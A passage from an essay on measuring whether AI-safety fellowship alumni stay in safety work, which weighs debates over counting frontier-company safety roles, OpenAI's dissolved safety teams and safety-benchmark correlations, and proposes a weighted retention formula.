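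The evidence on whether safety staff influence these companies is mixed. In a comment on Ngo's post, someone who worked on communications at DeepMind from 2018 recalled that the company guided researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as science fiction. Months of internal lobbying changed this, helped by the arrival of researchers such as Irving and Rohin Shah. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company had a chatbot before ChatGPT and held it back for fear of speeding up the race. Ngo gives Anthropic credit for that, but the company's leaders made the decision, so it doesn't show that a safety team could have forced it.

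Marks thinks joining a company to gain political leverage over it is currently a weak plan. He finds Anthropic's leaders responsive to good arguments, but expects employees' influence to shrink quickly as AI takes over more of the research. He also warned that company staff may overstate the good their employer does, a caution that applies to his own comments.

A fellow who wants to stay in safety doesn't have to join a frontier company. Marks recommended two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, as well as Transluce, where Dami Choi works, and the American and British government institutes that test AI. He also listed company safety teams, but thought it plausible that some people on those teams should move to the other organisations. In the LinkedIn count of short-programme alumni, most of those working in safety were at non-profits.

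But the outside jobs can be less secure. Jan Kulveit, whose research group in Prague studies the alignment of complex systems, wrote in the same discussion that in early 2023 the group thought of several ways to make language models more capable and chose not to publish them. It then struggled to keep people and raise money until about 2026. Kulveit pointed out that nobody gets credit for steps they don't take. Such choices don't appear in career records either, so a fellow who turned down a capabilities job looks the same as one who was never offered one.

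*Mikhail Samin's Shortform* takes a position between Ngo's and Marks's. Samin urges people not to work on capabilities at Anthropic, even if they believe the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier, but he has no strong view on alignment work there. For Samin, a fellow's team matters more than their employer, whereas FLI's pledge does not distinguish between teams.

The disagreement is partly about whether a company would have done the same safety work without the fellow. A commenter argued that companies will fix obvious faults anyway, because the faults embarrass them and drive away customers. Safety-minded people who fix them early may just help the company move faster, leaving less time for problems that nobody is paid to notice. Marks partly agreed, saying that researchers with no particular interest in safety can often do the alignment work that goes straight into products,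 so one more safety-minded person there may add little. Research on problems that don't yet affect customers is harder to replace, but a fellow doing it could have the same title and manager as one doing product work.

### Titles, teams and methods

Some jobs can be described equally well as safety work or product work. Joe Carlsmith explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he changed jobs to help design the character and constitution of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. That work affects what the model values and how it behaves, which is close to the centre of alignment, but it also affects how pleasant customers find the product. Someone classifying career outcomes could reasonably call it a safety role, though a reader persuaded by Ngo could reasonably disagree.

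The employer's reputation is no better a guide to whether a job contributes to AI safety. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives examples of company jobs far removed from research on AI's harms, including an IT support job at OpenAI looking after staff computers. A count based on employers could include such a job if it treated the whole company as a safety organisation.

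Published research helps identify safety researchers at these companies, but a coder who relied on it could miss Marks, who leads one of Anthropic's main safety teams. He says he publishes less than he used to because some of his work is routine, some depends on Anthropic's private training methods, and some would help competitors.

Even published safety results can be hard to separate from general progress. *Safetywashing*, a paper presented in the discussion of Ngo's post, found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks it tested correlated closely with models' general abilities. These included benchmarks for alignment with human preferences. A researcher could improve such a score just by making the model better at everything. The paper recommends publishing every safety benchmark with its correlation to general ability, which would give someone coding career outcomes firmer evidence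 than a job title.

Companies also close safety teams. The Next Web lists three that OpenAI has closed. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in mid-2023, promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years, and dissolved it in May 2024 after its two leaders left. One of them, Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when its leader left, and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, 16 months after creating it. By early 2026 most of the people best known for safety oversight at the company had left or moved to roles with undefined responsibilities.

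Collin Burns was on the Superalignment team, which formed in July 2023 and lasted about ten months. A funder that asked its fellows each June which team they were on would have no record of anyone on Superalignment. A yearly survey should therefore ask fellows for every team they have worked on since the last survey, with dates.

When a company dissolves a safety team, some members may continue the same project under another manager, while others may move to product work without changing their title. Ngo says he left OpenAI mainly because it dissolved the team he worked on under Miles Brundage, and that he could have stayed but with much less freedom in his research. If he had stayed, the public record of his job might not have changed.

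### A separate line for company safety roles

No coding rule can settle whether Marks or FLI is right, so a funder should report company safety roles separately and let readers include or exclude them. The figures below separate these roles for the six later fellows who have left their doctorates and the eight CHAI graduates who were not fellows. They use first jobs and the narrow coding.

| | Later fellows (6) | CHAI graduates (8) |
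|---|---|---|
| Safety work outside frontier companies | 1 to 2 | 1 to 4 |
| Safety role at a frontier company | 1 | 1 |
| Frontier company, role unclear | 1 | 1 |
| Retention if company safety roles count | 33–67% | 25–75% |
| Retention if they don't | 17–33% | 13–50% |

Leaving out company roles halves both ends of the range for the fellows. The whole difference comes from Burns and Jesse Mu, so the figures show how much this choice can change results for a small group, but little about fellows in general.

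Some readers will want something between the two rates. If S is the number of fellows in safety work outside frontier companies, L the number in safety roles at them and T the total, the adjusted rate is:

(S + w × L) / T

By the lowest counts, one of the six fellows has a safety job at a frontier AI company and one has a safety job elsewhere. The success rate is 33% if the company job counts fully and 17% if it doesn't count at all. A reader who thinks someone else would have done half of the company work equally well might count that job as half a success, which gives 25%.

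A retention rate can't represent FLI's position. If a company safety job is a net negative, w is below zero, and a fellow who leaves AI altogether should score higher than one who joins Anthropic's safety team. An ordinary retention rate that excludes company jobs counts both fellows the same way. With w at −1, the six fellows would score zero, which is a judgement about their combined effect, not a share of people.

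For each company job, the record should also show whether the work goes into products. Coders should keep unclear roles in a separate row, as the table does, because moving them all to capabilities, even out of caution, would be guessing. FLI could publish how many fellows have taken jobs that the pledge covers, without naming anyone. Outsiders can't collect that figure, but FLI should have it because it has to agree on a charity with every fellow who donates under the pledge.
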